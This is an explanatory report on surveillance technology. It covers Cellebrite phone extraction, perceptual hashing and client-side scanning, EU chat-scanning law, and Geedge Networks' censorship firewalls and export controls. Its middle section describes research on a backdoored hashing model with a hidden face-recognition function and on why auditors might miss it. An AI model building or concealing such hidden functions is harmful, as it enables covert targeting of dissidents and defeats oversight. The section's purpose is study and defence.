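GeoSpy and Clearview run searches on their own servers and can close an account at once. Cellebrite's equipment has traditionally worked offline on the customer's premises. When the company canceled its Russian contracts, the police stopped receiving updates but could still use the equipment they had.

Cellebrite's license mentions a "disabling code", and Access Now (2026), a digital-rights group, asked whether the company had ever used it on the Russian devices. Gee replied without answering the question. SC Media's *Russia reportedly hacked dissident’s phone with Cellebrite tools after company cut ties* (2026) reported that Cellebrite claimed it could stop devices from working after March 2021, and that it was unclear why this had not happened in Pivovarov's case.

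Gee argued instead that any use in Russia after March 2021 was unauthorized and that old equipment soon becomes useless against modern phones. He is probably right about the long run, because phone makers keep changing their security. But three months after the cancellation, the Russian police used Cellebrite on Pivovarov's iPhone 12, a model less than a year old. Old equipment also works on old phones, which many people still carry. In 2019, Forbes found used Cellebrite devices on eBay for as little as $100.

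Cellebrite now says it is moving all its licenses to subscriptions, and that a device will stop working as soon as its license expires. This would be an improvement, since an expiry date can take effect without an internet connection. But if the company cancels a one-year license after a month and can't reach the device, the customer might still be able to use it for another 11 months. Shorter licenses would shorten that period but inconvenience honest police forces in places with poor connections.

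Cellebrite also has to decide when to cut off a customer. It has ended business in Serbia, Russia, Belarus, Bangladesh, Hong Kong and China, in several cases after campaigns or published evidence of abuse. Citizen Lab found no sign that the company had cut off customers in Jordan or Kenya. Cellebrite may have undisclosed reasons, or it may accept a local warrant or cybercrime charge as sufficient justification.

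### What a judge can add

A court can consider the individual case, which a vendor almost never sees. Since a 2014 Supreme Court decision, police in the United States have generally needed a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2024 that national laws must define the types of offenses for which police may search a phone, that searches must be proportionate, and that a court or an independent authority must approve them in advance. In January 2026, France's highest criminal court compared extracting data from a prisoner's phone to a search of the person and required a judge's authorization or the owner's consent.

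These rulings leave police with wide discretion. Davy Wang, a lawyer with the German Society for Civil Rights, would like phone searches limited to serious crime, but the EU court did not impose that limit. His organization supported a journalist, Hendrik Torner, whose phone Bavarian police searched after he covered a protest. Wang told Statewatch that the police should have looked for a single message but went through photos and videos and wrote a profile of Torner's left-wing connections. Torner has appealed to Germany's Constitutional Court.

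A judge could limit such a search to one account, one person or a range of dates. This would have made a large difference to the young Jordanian activist if the judge had been willing to set a limit and someone had checked that the police obeyed it. In countries where courts routinely jail critics, judicial approval offers little protection. Amnesty had similar doubts about Serbia, where observers have often reported political influence on judges and prosecutors.

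Judges should also decide what happens to the copy afterward. In 2025, Manchester police arrested a woman whom Statewatch calls Lena and seized her devices, then told her six months later that they would take no further action. Her Signal messages, including some that the app had automatically deleted, later appeared in the evidence against another activist. Detectives often use one suspect's messages against another, and few people would object to this in a murder case. But Lena could have got her phone back and faced no charges without knowing that the police still had her conversations.

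### Reading the traces

The researchers who exposed these cases also used phone forensics. Amnesty collected logs with its own tools, including the open-source Mobile Verification Toolkit, and reconstructed what someone had done to a phone and when, much as a police examiner reconstructs what a suspect did. Amnesty and Google's security researchers used logs from a Serbian protest organizer's phone to identify a previously unknown Android flaw that Cellebrite's product exploited, and developers fixed it. The fix protects millions of phones, but it may also have kept some detectives out of the phones of dangerous suspects, at least until Cellebrite found another way in.

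This kind of detection works only if the police return the phone and the owner reaches a specialist. Citizen Lab advises people not to erase a returned phone before an expert has examined it, because a factory reset will probably destroy the evidence. Its researchers know of dozens more cases in Jordan, but nobody can use these cases to estimate what share of Cellebrite's 3 million annual investigations involve abuse, because people who suspect surveillance and know whom to ask are not a random sample.

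The traces usually identify the product but not the customer. The iPhones in Jordan and Russia had recorded the same identifier, so the researchers had to work out who had used the tool from dates and custody records. Citizen Lab wants Cellebrite to leave a unique, cryptographically signed mark for each customer on every phone it copies, and to keep a matching log that nobody can alter. The company could then trace an abuse to one agency and cut off only that agency. The mark would be on the victim's own phone, unlike the audit log of a plate-reader network, which police may refuse to release.

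Police might object that examiners should change as little as possible on a device that may become evidence. But the tools already leave traces, and a documented mark would be easier to explain in court than an unexplained app. A mark would also reveal a secret search to the owner. Secrecy may sometimes be justified, such as during a continuing investigation into a trafficking ring, but it also allowed Serbian officers to return phones with spyware on them.

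Gee complained that Citizen Lab had not investigated Magnet, a fellow Canadian organization, and asked whether the lab was biased against a company founded in Israel. His complaint doesn't weaken the forensic findings, which anyone with the phones and the signed files could check. But it is fair about the wider record, because researchers have learned to recognize Cellebrite's traces and so are more likely to catch its customers than a competitor's. Other vendors' tools have reached abusive police forces too. In 2021, *The New York Times* found MSAB equipment in the budget of Myanmar's police, and MSAB's chairman said that some of its older technology had ended up there but that it no longer sold to the country. Researchers could compare vendors fairly if every vendor had to leave a signed mark.

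## Scanning phones for known images: one matcher, many possible targets

Cellebrite's customers can search a phone only after they have seized it. Client-side scanning would put a search program on everybody's phone in advance. Before the owner sent a picture, the program would compare it with a list of known child-abuse images and report any match. Companies already make this comparison on their own servers, using a technique called perceptual hashing.

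### How a picture becomes a code

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if the file changes at all. For example, SHA-256 turns "hello" into a hash that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. This helps prove that nobody has altered a piece of evidence, but it doesn't help find copies of a picture, because apps often resize and recompress pictures and each new version has an unrelated hash.

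A perceptual hash changes only a little when the picture changes a little. One simple method shrinks the picture to a small grid and calculates the average brightness. It then writes 1 for each cell brighter than average and 0 for the rest. This invented example has eight cells, with brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

| Picture | Brightness of the cells | Average | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
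| Listed image | 200, 190, 60, 50, 180, 120, 40, 160 | 125 | 11001001 |
| Recompressed copy | 204, 188, 66, 52, 176, 131, 44, 163 | 128 | 11001101 |
| Unrelated picture | 30, 170, 150, 60, 40, 190, 180, 20 | 105 | 01100110 |

Every brightness value in the copy differs from the original, but only one digit of the code does. The unrelated picture's code differs in six digits. If *H*(*X*) is the code of a new picture and *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the codes on the list, the program reports a match when

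distance(*H*(*X*), *dᵢ*) < *T*

for at least one listed code. With *T* set at 2, the program would flag the copy and ignore the unrelated picture. A higher *T* catches more heavily edited copies, but it also flags more innocent pictures.

Real systems, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, use much longer codes. Many newer systems compute the code with a neural network trained on edited copies of pictures.

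### What matching on servers finds

American companies must report child-abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC received 21.3 million reports that year, containing 61.8 million files. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique, and the rest were repeats. Pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

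Matching lets a company find and remove such pictures without making an employee look at each one again. It also lets NCMEC's analysts concentrate on unfamiliar images, which may show a child who is still in danger. At the end of 2025, the center was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Its analysts review an image or video at least three times before they add its hash to the list.

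The number of reports is a poor measure of how many offenders the police can catch. More than 10% of the companies' reports didn't contain enough information to show where the offense happened. Amazon's AI business sent more than 1.1 million reports about suspected abuse images in training data, none with useful details about offenders or victims. The total also includes reports of adults enticing children online, which image matching can't detect. Matching also can't find a new picture until somebody adds it to a list.

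### Apple's plan to check photos on the phone

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the company's server can't check its pictures against a list of known images. Client-side scanning does this check on the phone, before the message is encrypted. The phone stores only hashes of the listed images, because distributing the images themselves would be a crime.

In August 2021, Apple announced that it would use a neural network called NeuralHash to check photos on American users' devices during upload to its iCloud storage service. Apple would be able to open the matching photos only after an account had about 30 of them, and an employee would review them before the company reported anyone. Apple presented this as more private than searching everyone's photos on its servers.

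Within two weeks, outsiders had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced two different pictures with the same code. Apple replied that a second check on its servers would catch such false matches. But security researchers and civil-liberties groups objected mainly to the precedent. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later made largely the same argument as its critics, that scanning for one kind of content could open the way to mass surveillance.

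### Who writes the list

Whoever controls the list of hashes decides whether the program looks for abuse images or protest posters, and a phone's owner can't tell which, because a hash doesn't reveal the picture. Journalists can't lawfully ask for the original images behind a list of abuse hashes, so they can't check it the way they can check a leaked list of blocked websites.

Governments already censor pictures by matching. In 2019, Citizen Lab found that the Chinese messaging app WeChat kept a list of hashes of forbidden images, including political ones, and blocked matching pictures in private chats. WeChat used cryptographic hashes, so a slight edit could get a picture past the list at first. A perceptual hash would be harder to evade.

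Matching on servers carries the same risk. Companies in democracies have used it against child abuse for more than a decade, and supporters can fairly say that it hasn't usually led to censorship. But scanning on the phone also reaches encrypted messages, which people often choose because the company can't read them. anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) cites a 2021 paper in which security researchers argued that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices.

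Ordinary matching finds only copies of listed pictures. A security ministry could use it to find everyone who had shared a particular poster, but not to find a new photograph of the poster's designer.

### A matcher that also recognized a face

Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, removed that limit. They considered an agency that supplies the hashing model to messaging companies, perhaps under a legal mandate, and receives the pictures the system flags. The agency secretly wants to find new photographs of one person.

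The team started with a neural network that had won a Facebook competition for finding copied images. The network turns each picture into a code of 256 numbers. During normal training, software makes two edited versions of every picture, then adjusts the network to give those versions similar codes and different pictures dissimilar ones. The team trained ten ordinary models this way on a million images.

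They then trained ten more models, each with a different target person from a public collection of face photographs. These models learned to give similar codes to 100 different photographs of the target. They also learned to give dissimilar codes to photographs of anybody else, even two of the same person, so that they would not become general face-recognition programs like Clearview's. The training combined the errors on the two tasks, with a weight *w* that set the importance of the hidden one:

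total error = (1 − *w*) × copy-detection error + *w* × face-recognition error.

The team tested each model on new photographs of its target and on photographs of more than 7,000 other people. The table gives the median results.

| Measure | Ordinary models | Dual-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| New photos of the target flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| Wrong flags per million photos of other people | 5.7 | 82.7 |
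| Edited copies of listed images found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Precision when finding copies | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| Overall copy-detection score, out of 100 | 59.4 | 59.2 |

Adding the hidden task made almost no difference to performance on the declared one. Results for the hidden task varied considerably between targets and were much worse when there were fewer than 50 training photographs of the person. But a single model trained to detect all ten people flagged 51.3% of their new photographs.

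To switch on the hidden function, the agency also has to add something to the list. A hundred pictures of a dissident would look suspicious to anyone who checked the originals, but Jain and colleagues found that one code near the average of the target's photographs worked about as well. They then altered an unrelated picture to give it that code. They used dog photographs in place of illegal images, and the altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals. If an agency did this with a real abuse image, NCMEC's three reviews would probably not expose it, because the picture would belong on the list.

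The false matches would be a practical problem. People send about 4.5 billion images a day on the main encrypted services, according to the paper. If all of these showed faces, the system would wrongly flag about 370,000 a day as the target, who might appear in only a few. The true number would be lower, since many pictures contain no faces. The false matches would not necessarily protect the target, because an agency could run an ordinary face-recognition program on the flagged pictures to narrow them down.

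### Whether an inspector would notice

Jain and colleagues argue that an auditor with the model and the list of hashes would probably miss the second function. The model doesn't react to faces in general. Its internal activity also looked similar for photographs of people other than the target and for the ordinary pictures in the copy-detection test.

Error statistics wouldn't help much in detecting the hidden function either. When the team compared more than a million ordinary pictures with a list of a million others, the ordinary system wrongly flagged 2,873 per million and the dual-purpose one 2,774. At the first rate, 4.5 billion pictures a day would produce about 13 million false alarms, so any real system would need a stricter threshold. Even at a stricter threshold that gave 99% precision on copies, the dual-purpose models still flagged 65.5% of the target's photographs.

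The team does not claim that the function is undetectable. An auditor with photographs of the target would see the system flag them unusually often, but would first have to guess whom to test. Auditors could run photographs of several thousand activists and journalists through the model, which might expose a well-known target but not an obscure one. The team compared internal activity only by eye, and a more systematic search for hidden functions might do better. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that someone could build such a model than that inspectors would miss it. No government is known to have built one.

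### Protecting the list and checking the model

Apple offered several safeguards in 2021. It would use a hash only if child-safety organizations in at least two countries had supplied it. It promised to refuse government demands to add other images and planned to publish a code that would let users confirm their phones had the same hash list as everyone else's. Its employees would review matches before reporting them.

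In 2023, Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton University proposed stronger checks on the list, using cryptographic proofs. These would show that outside groups had approved the list, or that a particular lawful picture was not on it, without revealing the rest. A campaigner could ask for proof that a protest poster was not on the list.

| Safeguard | Political image on the list | Hidden function in the model |
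|---|---|---|
| Approval by several organizations | Helps if they are independent | Helps little, because the altered image looks genuine |
| Company's promise to refuse | Depends on the company and local law | Useless if the company doesn't know about the function |
| Proofs about the list | Can reveal unapproved entries | Don't examine the model |
| Human review of matches | Works if reviewers are independent | May help, if reviewers notice the pattern |

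Human review is the only one of these that might reveal a hidden function, because a reviewer would see an ordinary photograph of a person instead of an abuse image. But a reviewer who sees many false alarms each day could easily dismiss the photograph as another false alarm. If the reviewers work for the agency that planted the function, the agency wants them to see these photographs. Apple's threshold of 30 matches would delay the first report about an account, but perhaps not for long if the target often sends selfies.

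A more direct remedy is to let outsiders check how the developer trained the model. Jain and colleagues trained their model without any abuse images, so a developer could publish the training pictures and code for others to repeat the training. Messaging companies could also train their own models instead of accepting one from a government. Neither measure would keep political pictures off the list, so a phone-scanning system would need safeguards for both the list and the model.

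### Europe's temporary law

EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of private messages. From 2021, a temporary exception let companies voluntarily search them for child abuse. It expired on April 3, 2026, after negotiations on an extension failed. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) quoted a spokesperson who said that members of the European Parliament had insisted on changing the exception's scope. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reported that Catherine De Bolle, head of the EU's police agency, had "grave concerns" about the loss of evidence.

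The exception returned in July as Regulation 2026/1881, the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), which lasts until April 3, 2028. It allows but does not require companies to look for known abuse images, new ones and grooming, meaning attempts by adults to win a child's trust for sexual abuse. It excludes audio and any communication "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" seem to rule out client-side scanning, which checks a message before the phone encrypts it. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) names WhatsApp and Signal among the exempt services.

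The regulation permits scanning only to deal with child sexual abuse, so a company that scanned for protest posters would break the law. This legal limit is stronger than Apple's promise. Companies must also consult a data-protection authority about their technology and publish its error rates every year. The consultation could include examining the model. The error rates probably wouldn't expose a function like the one Jain and colleagues built, which barely changed the total number of false alarms.

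The law requires a person to confirm new abuse images and suspected grooming before a company reports them. It has no such rule for matches with listed images, although it requires general human oversight. It also calls a hash a "unique" signature, which is not strictly true of perceptual hashes, as the altered dog pictures show.

### The dispute over a permanent law

The European Commission proposed permanent rules in May 2022 that included scanning encrypted messages. The Council, which represents the member states, dropped compulsory scanning from its own version in November 2025. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes critics who feared that the new version would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

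The Council and Parliament now disagree mainly about whose messages companies may search. Meister (2026) describes the choice in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* as one between letting services choose to scan all users and requiring them to scan suspects. According to a German diplomatic cable from November, summarized in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*, at least nine governments want companies to be able to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants searches only for known images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Parliament wants a judge to give this approval.

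The governments also disagree among themselves. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) summarizes a note from Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency. Some member states oppose orders against specific users, while others oppose orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning. Ireland therefore had no mandate to accept Parliament's approach to private messages.

The best argument for scanning everyone is that it can find offenders whom nobody suspects, whereas a targeted order needs a suspect. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles its own list of abuse images, says that matching is effective and protects privacy. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports the charity's warning that children's safety was at risk unless negotiators reached an agreement "without delay". The Commission's representative said that uncertainty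 about the law kept some companies from searching throughout the EU. Spain's representative pointed to more than 1,000 abuse videos that campaigners had found on TikTok. Those videos are weaker evidence for searching private messages, because the campaigners presumably didn't need access to private messages to find them.

Opponents object to searching people whom nobody suspects. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, argues that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful just because companies do it voluntarily. He would limit searches to known images and named suspects, require a judge's order, and protect messages between lawyers and clients, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, reports that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open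 letter against indiscriminate scanning. A German digital-rights group says that the Commission's own review was inconclusive on whether mass scanning is proportionate.

The case for scanning is strongest for known images, because the software can ignore pictures that don't match without anyone seeing them. It is weaker for new images and grooming, because the software has to judge private content and an employee then has to look at whatever it flags, including family photographs and conversations between teenagers. A law limited to known images would avoid much of this intrusion, but it would miss the newest abuse, and searching everyone would still go further than Parliament wants.

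In June, negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. But Reuter reports that a document leaked on December 1 contained an Irish proposal to delete the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. The member states' ambassadors met on December 2, and negotiators hope to finish on December 8. If they fail, the temporary law, which excludes encrypted messages, will remain in force until April 2028.

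## Network traffic classification and export licenses: Geedge Networks

Encryption hides what a message contains, but whoever runs the network can still see how much data passes, in which direction and when. A traffic classifier is a program that uses these patterns to identify the kind of traffic. Security teams use classifiers to find malware, and governments use them to find and block tools for getting around censorship.

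Geedge Networks, a Chinese company founded in 2018, sells governments equipment that classifies network traffic. Its internal files leaked in 2025. A European or American company may need an export license to sell a similar product abroad, and its government decides whether to grant one partly based on what the buyer says the product is for.

### What encryption leaves visible

Data crosses the internet in small units called packets, which most websites now encrypt with a protocol called TLS. *CenShaper* (2026), a study of how to disguise such traffic, assumes that a censor between a user and a website can't read the packets but can record their sizes, directions and arrival times. The censor also sees the addresses of both computers and, on many connections, the website's name.

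Different activities leave different patterns. A voice call sends small packets both ways at a steady rate, while a video arrives in large bursts. Malware often contacts its controller at regular intervals to ask for instructions. One simple measure of this is

irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between connections / average gap.

If a program connects to the same server after gaps of 300, 304, 298, 302 and 296 seconds, the average gap is 300 seconds and the standard deviation is about 2.8. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives an irregularity of 0.009. Someone reading the news might connect after gaps of 5, 40, 10, 600 and 95 seconds, for an irregularity of 1.5. The first pattern suggests automated traffic, though it may only be an email program checking for new messages.

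A classifier therefore combines many such measurements. Its developers record connections whose purpose they know and train a model to distinguish those purposes. The model then estimates how likely each new connection is to have a given purpose.

Some classifiers try to identify the exact page a person is reading. *A Web Traffic Analysis Attack Using Only Timing Information* (2014) describes earlier research that recognized encrypted pages from the number and size of their parts, with a success rate of 75%. A defense that made packets more uniform cut another attack's success rate to 10%, but the 2014 attack didn't need packet sizes. According to *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025), a state that can monitor both ends of a connection may also link a user to a destination by comparing the timing or volume of traffic at each end.

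### The same task for defenders and censors

A hospital's security team may want to know whether a program on one of its computers is sending patient records to a criminal. The team could decrypt everything staff send, but that would expose private messages. A traffic classifier is less intrusive. The American network equipment company Cisco has sold one for this purpose since 2017.

A censor looks for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's real destination, and for free tools such as Tor and Psiphon. Malware authors and the developers of these tools both try to make their traffic look like ordinary browsing, so research on detecting one can help detect the other. Defenders and censors train the model on different examples and respond differently to a match.

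### False matches on a national network

Their mistakes also have very different consequences. Suppose that a country has about as many internet users as Myanmar, that each user makes 300 connections a day, and that a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The connection count and error rate are invented.

| | Company | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 33 million |
| Connections a day | 300,000 | About 10 billion |
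| Harmless connections flagged a day | About 300 | About 10 million |

The company's analysts can sort the 300 alerts and look at the worst. Nobody can review 10 million, so a national system has to block them automatically or let them through. If one connection in 1,000 uses a circumvention tool and the classifier finds 90% of those, then

precision = 9 million / (9 million + 10 million) ≈ 47%.

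More than half of the blocked connections would be harmless, with about one harmless connection blocked per day for every three users. Most of the people affected would see only a page that failed to load. The true base rate is hard to find. ChinaFile's *Leaked Documents Show the Success of China’s VPN Crackdown* (2026) points out that the crackdown has made it harder for outsiders to estimate how many people in China still get around censorship.

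*CenShaper* assumes that censors need a very low rate of false matches because circumvention traffic is so rare. Whether they do depends on how much damage from false matches a government will accept. *Network Traffic Obfuscation and Automated Internet Censorship* (2016) gives the example of Iran, which interfered with encrypted traffic in February 2012 although almost none of it was likely meant to evade censorship.

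Antipov (2026) reports in *Слив исходников, 500 репозиториев и баг с DNS* that a Geedge rule meant to catch Psiphon in Ethiopia also affected TikTok, the BBC, CNN and *The New York Times*. Geedge's developers added popular sites to a list of exceptions. A small clinic's website would be much less likely to get onto such a list.

### What Geedge sells

Geedge's co-founder and chief scientist is Fang Binxing, widely known as the father of the Great Firewall, China's national censorship system. A group that included the digital forensics laboratory InterSecLab, Amnesty International, Justice For Myanmar, the Tor Project and several news outlets spent months studying more than 100,000 of the company's documents and published its findings in September 2025. Days later, the activist group Enlace Hacktivista released 572 gibibytes of files, though about four-fifths of that was installable software.

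Geedge's main product is Tiangou Secure Gateway (TSG), a firewall that internet providers install in their data centers. It identifies the protocols and apps in passing traffic and applies the government's rules. TSG can drop packets, send forged replies, break or slow connections, and redirect web requests. Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) describes two companion products, Network Zodiac and Cyber Narrator. Network Zodiac maintains the system. The files describe Cyber Narrator as a tool for "hunting" the addresses of proxies, the intermediary servers that circumvention tools use.

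Cyber Narrator can also track individuals. *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (Global Voices, 2025) describes a version that Geedge tested in Xinjiang, where China has carried out a long crackdown on Uyghurs. This version can map a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups, apps and websites. Another feature sends an alert when a chosen person enters an area, changes SIM cards or uses a circumvention tool.

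Geedge also works against fraud. Global Voices reports that its project in Jiangsu province involved a scam-detection system. Another file lists rules that block fraudulent apps and gambling sites on a mobile network in the city of Quanzhou. Many people would welcome such rules, but the operator of this kind of firewall can add a news site to the same list.

### Deployments and sales claims

For *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6.9 million working domain names from the leak and tested which were blocked in China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria. The table compares their results with the deployments the investigators found in the files.

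| Customer | Evidence in the leaked files | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | One of the first foreign customers for TSG | None from inside the country |
| Ethiopia | Work from about 2021, including the Psiphon rule | None from inside the country |
| Pakistan | Equipment at four sites in December 2023 | 113,796 of the domains blocked |
| Myanmar | Pilot in 2022; later, equipment in 26 data centers of 13 providers | 3,131 of the domains blocked |
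| "A24" | A national customer not yet identified | None |

The evidence of deployment is strongest for Myanmar and Pakistan, for which the leaked files include network diagrams, site lists and maintenance records. The domain tests are weaker evidence because they show that a site is blocked but not whose equipment blocks it. Sheffey and colleagues also warn that a domain's appearance in the leak doesn't mean that Geedge's customers censor it. The files contain few lists of blocked sites because those lists belong to customers.

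Other statements are only claims or plans. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025) reports Geedge's claim on its website that more than 40 "global service providers" use its technology, without naming a country. A job advertisement mentioned business trips to Malaysia, Bahrain, Algeria and India as well as Pakistan, but this doesn't show that Geedge has customers there. Global Voices wrote that the company helped Myanmar's military government block 55 apps, but Justice For Myanmar describes only a list of 55 priority apps that Geedge supplied, and an app on the list may still have worked.

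Geedge's files also mark nine commercial VPNs as "resolved", meaning that staff had found ways to identify their traffic. There is some outside evidence for Psiphon. The Globe and Mail reports that Geedge developed a tool to find the servers that Psiphon's app used, and that measurements showed very limited access to Psiphon in Myanmar from June 2024 to March 2025. But one of Psiphon's analysts said it gained users there during the worst disruptions because other tools were doing no better.

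The harm to individuals is harder to trace. Justice For Myanmar cites nearly 1,500 arrests in Myanmar between 2022 and 2024 over social media posts, and says Geedge's system can locate a mobile user in real time. The group argues that the company may be aiding crimes against humanity and calls for further investigation. Police can find the author of a public post in other ways, so the arrests alone don't show that police used Geedge's equipment.

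### The companies' replies

Geedge did not answer The Globe and Mail's detailed questions, and neither did China's foreign ministry or internet regulator. Frontiir, an internet provider in Myanmar with investment from British, Norwegian and Danish development funds, denied having Geedge hardware. Justice For Myanmar and InterSecLab think the denial is false, and the leak includes a diagram of the equipment in Frontiir's data center in Yangon. The owner of ATOM, another provider, said it did not conduct unlawful mass surveillance but would neither confirm nor deny that third-party systems existed.

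The French company Thales confirmed that Geedge was a customer, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investigation reveals that a Chinese company is allegedly exporting censorship technologies* (2025). Geedge used Thales's Sentinel product to restrict its software to customers with a valid license. Thales said that Geedge's software "does not rely on Sentinel to function", but Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) says that Geedge's machines won't operate without it. Both could be roughly right, since Sentinel does no filtering but can stop a customer's copy from starting.

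### Links to academic research

Geedge works closely with Mesalab, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. InterSecLab found that the company shared data about its foreign customers' internet users with students there. The leaked code supports this finding. Sheffey and colleagues found that the largest number of blocked domains came from datasets in Mesalab's repositories, which seem to come from monitoring real networks. The files' labels suggest that these networks were in Ethiopia, which would mean that Mesalab had Ethiopians' browsing data for use in research.

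Geedge also benefited from research published elsewhere. Antipov reports that one of TSG's three main modules for recognizing apps used libprotoident, an open-source library. Researchers at the University of Waikato in New Zealand developed libprotoident to classify traffic while reading as little of its content as possible, partly to protect users' privacy. A second module used Qosmos ixEngine, a commercial product that the Swedish company Enea has owned since 2016. Antipov doesn't explain how Geedge obtained ixEngine.

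Researchers have since used the leak to investigate censorship. In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) rebuilt TSG, ran it in a laboratory, and found quirks they could look for on real networks. For example, TSG's reader for domain-name requests handles a chain of 17 internal references but fails at the 18th, as does one part of the Great Firewall.

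This is good evidence that China uses TSG's code, or closely related code, in its own system, but only in part of it. Cimpanu (2026) notes in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* that the match covers one of the three known systems that forge replies to domain-name requests in China. The team also found many weaknesses in the code, which developers of circumvention tools may be able to use.

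Ablove and colleagues did not publish their working copy, but Antipov reports that they will share it on request with responsible researchers and organizations that don't deploy censorship systems. As with VeriDark's cleaned posts, the original files are already public, so the restriction mainly means that people without access must assemble them themselves.

### An export license as a stated-purpose agreement

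Applying for an export license is like filling in VeriDark's application forms, except that a government reads the answers and can prosecute an exporter who lies. The buyer signs an end-use statement specifying who will use the item and for what. The exporter submits it, and the licensing authority decides whether to believe it.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries on a common list of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Its members include the United States, Russia and most of the European Union. Each country still writes its own law and decides on its own licenses.

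In December 2013, after reports that Libya and Bahrain had used European products against dissidents, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added two kinds of surveillance technology to their export control list. The entry on network surveillance covers only equipment for large national networks that analyzes traffic by application, extracts both content and details such as sender and time, and indexes the results. The equipment must also be specially designed to search by personal identifiers, such as names, and to map a person's or group's contacts. Equipment that lacks even one of these features is not covered.

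A firewall that only recognized and blocked VPNs would therefore probably not need a license under this entry. Cyber Narrator's relationship graphs come closer to meeting the definition. The entry also exempts equipment specially designed for marketing or for managing network quality, and companies often sell traffic classifiers for network management.

### Why security researchers objected

The other 2013 entry concerns intrusion software, which gets past a device's defenses to take data or run the intruder's instructions. The members wanted to control companies that sell spyware to governments, so they listed the systems that create, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not list the software itself, because then exporting an infected laptop would have required a license.

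In export law, "technology" includes know-how. A researcher who finds a flaw in software often writes a program that exploits it and emails the program to the software's maker as proof. If the maker is abroad, the email could count as an export. When the United States proposed its version of the rule in 2015, Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of Japan's version. Delays would have helped criminals, who could keep using a flaw while the researcher waited for permission to report it.

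The United States dropped its proposal and reopened negotiations with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted ordinary software updates and technology exchanged to report and fix vulnerabilities or to respond to attacks. The list still covers programs that generate or deliver intrusion software, but the narrower phrase "command and control" replaced broad wording about operating and communicating with such software. American rules based on the new text took effect in March 2022, with a further exception for many cybersecurity exports.

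The amendment removed the worst problem because it covers an activity that people can describe fairly clearly. Defensive uses of traffic classification are harder to separate from censorship this way, because a defender and a censor may buy the same equipment, and neither has to report anything.

### The European Union's 2021 regulation

Amnesty International's *Out of control* (2020) criticized the EU's earlier export law for failing to control digital surveillance. Regulation 2021/821 replaced that law in September 2021. It defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analyzing data from information and telecommunication systems.

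Items on the EU's control list always need a license for export outside the Union. Under Article 5 of the EU's dual-use regulation, cyber-surveillance items that aren't on the list also need one if the authorities warn the exporter that the items may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks show that the buyer intends such a use, the exporter must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a license.

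The European Commission's October 2024 guidelines advise exporters to examine what a product can do, who will use it and whether the buyer might pass it on. They also list warning signs, such as a buyer's record of abuses. Under the guidelines, a company must notify the authorities only if it actually knows about the intended misuse. A company can't avoid this duty by failing to ask, but it has a financial interest in the sale it is judging.

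The definition has a gap for censorship, because blocking a website isn't surveillance. The regulation's introduction also says that items for network security generally don't raise the same concern, and a company could describe a classifier that blocks VPNs as a network security tool. Member states may control unlisted items on human-rights grounds under Article 9, but each government decides whether to do so.

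The Commission updated the control list in November 2025, partly because Russia's membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement has made agreement there difficult. The update dealt mainly with fields such as quantum computing and chipmaking and did not change the definition of cyber-surveillance. The regulation calls for a full evaluation between September 2026 and September 2028, which would be a chance to extend the controls to censorship equipment.

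### From end-use statement to decision

A licensing officer might have to judge a sale of technology like that in Pakistan's telephone interception system. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) reports that the German company Utimaco and the Emirati company Datafusion supplied most of the system's technology. Because the German government refused to answer parliamentary questions about export licenses for the two companies, the example below is an invented sale of a similar product.

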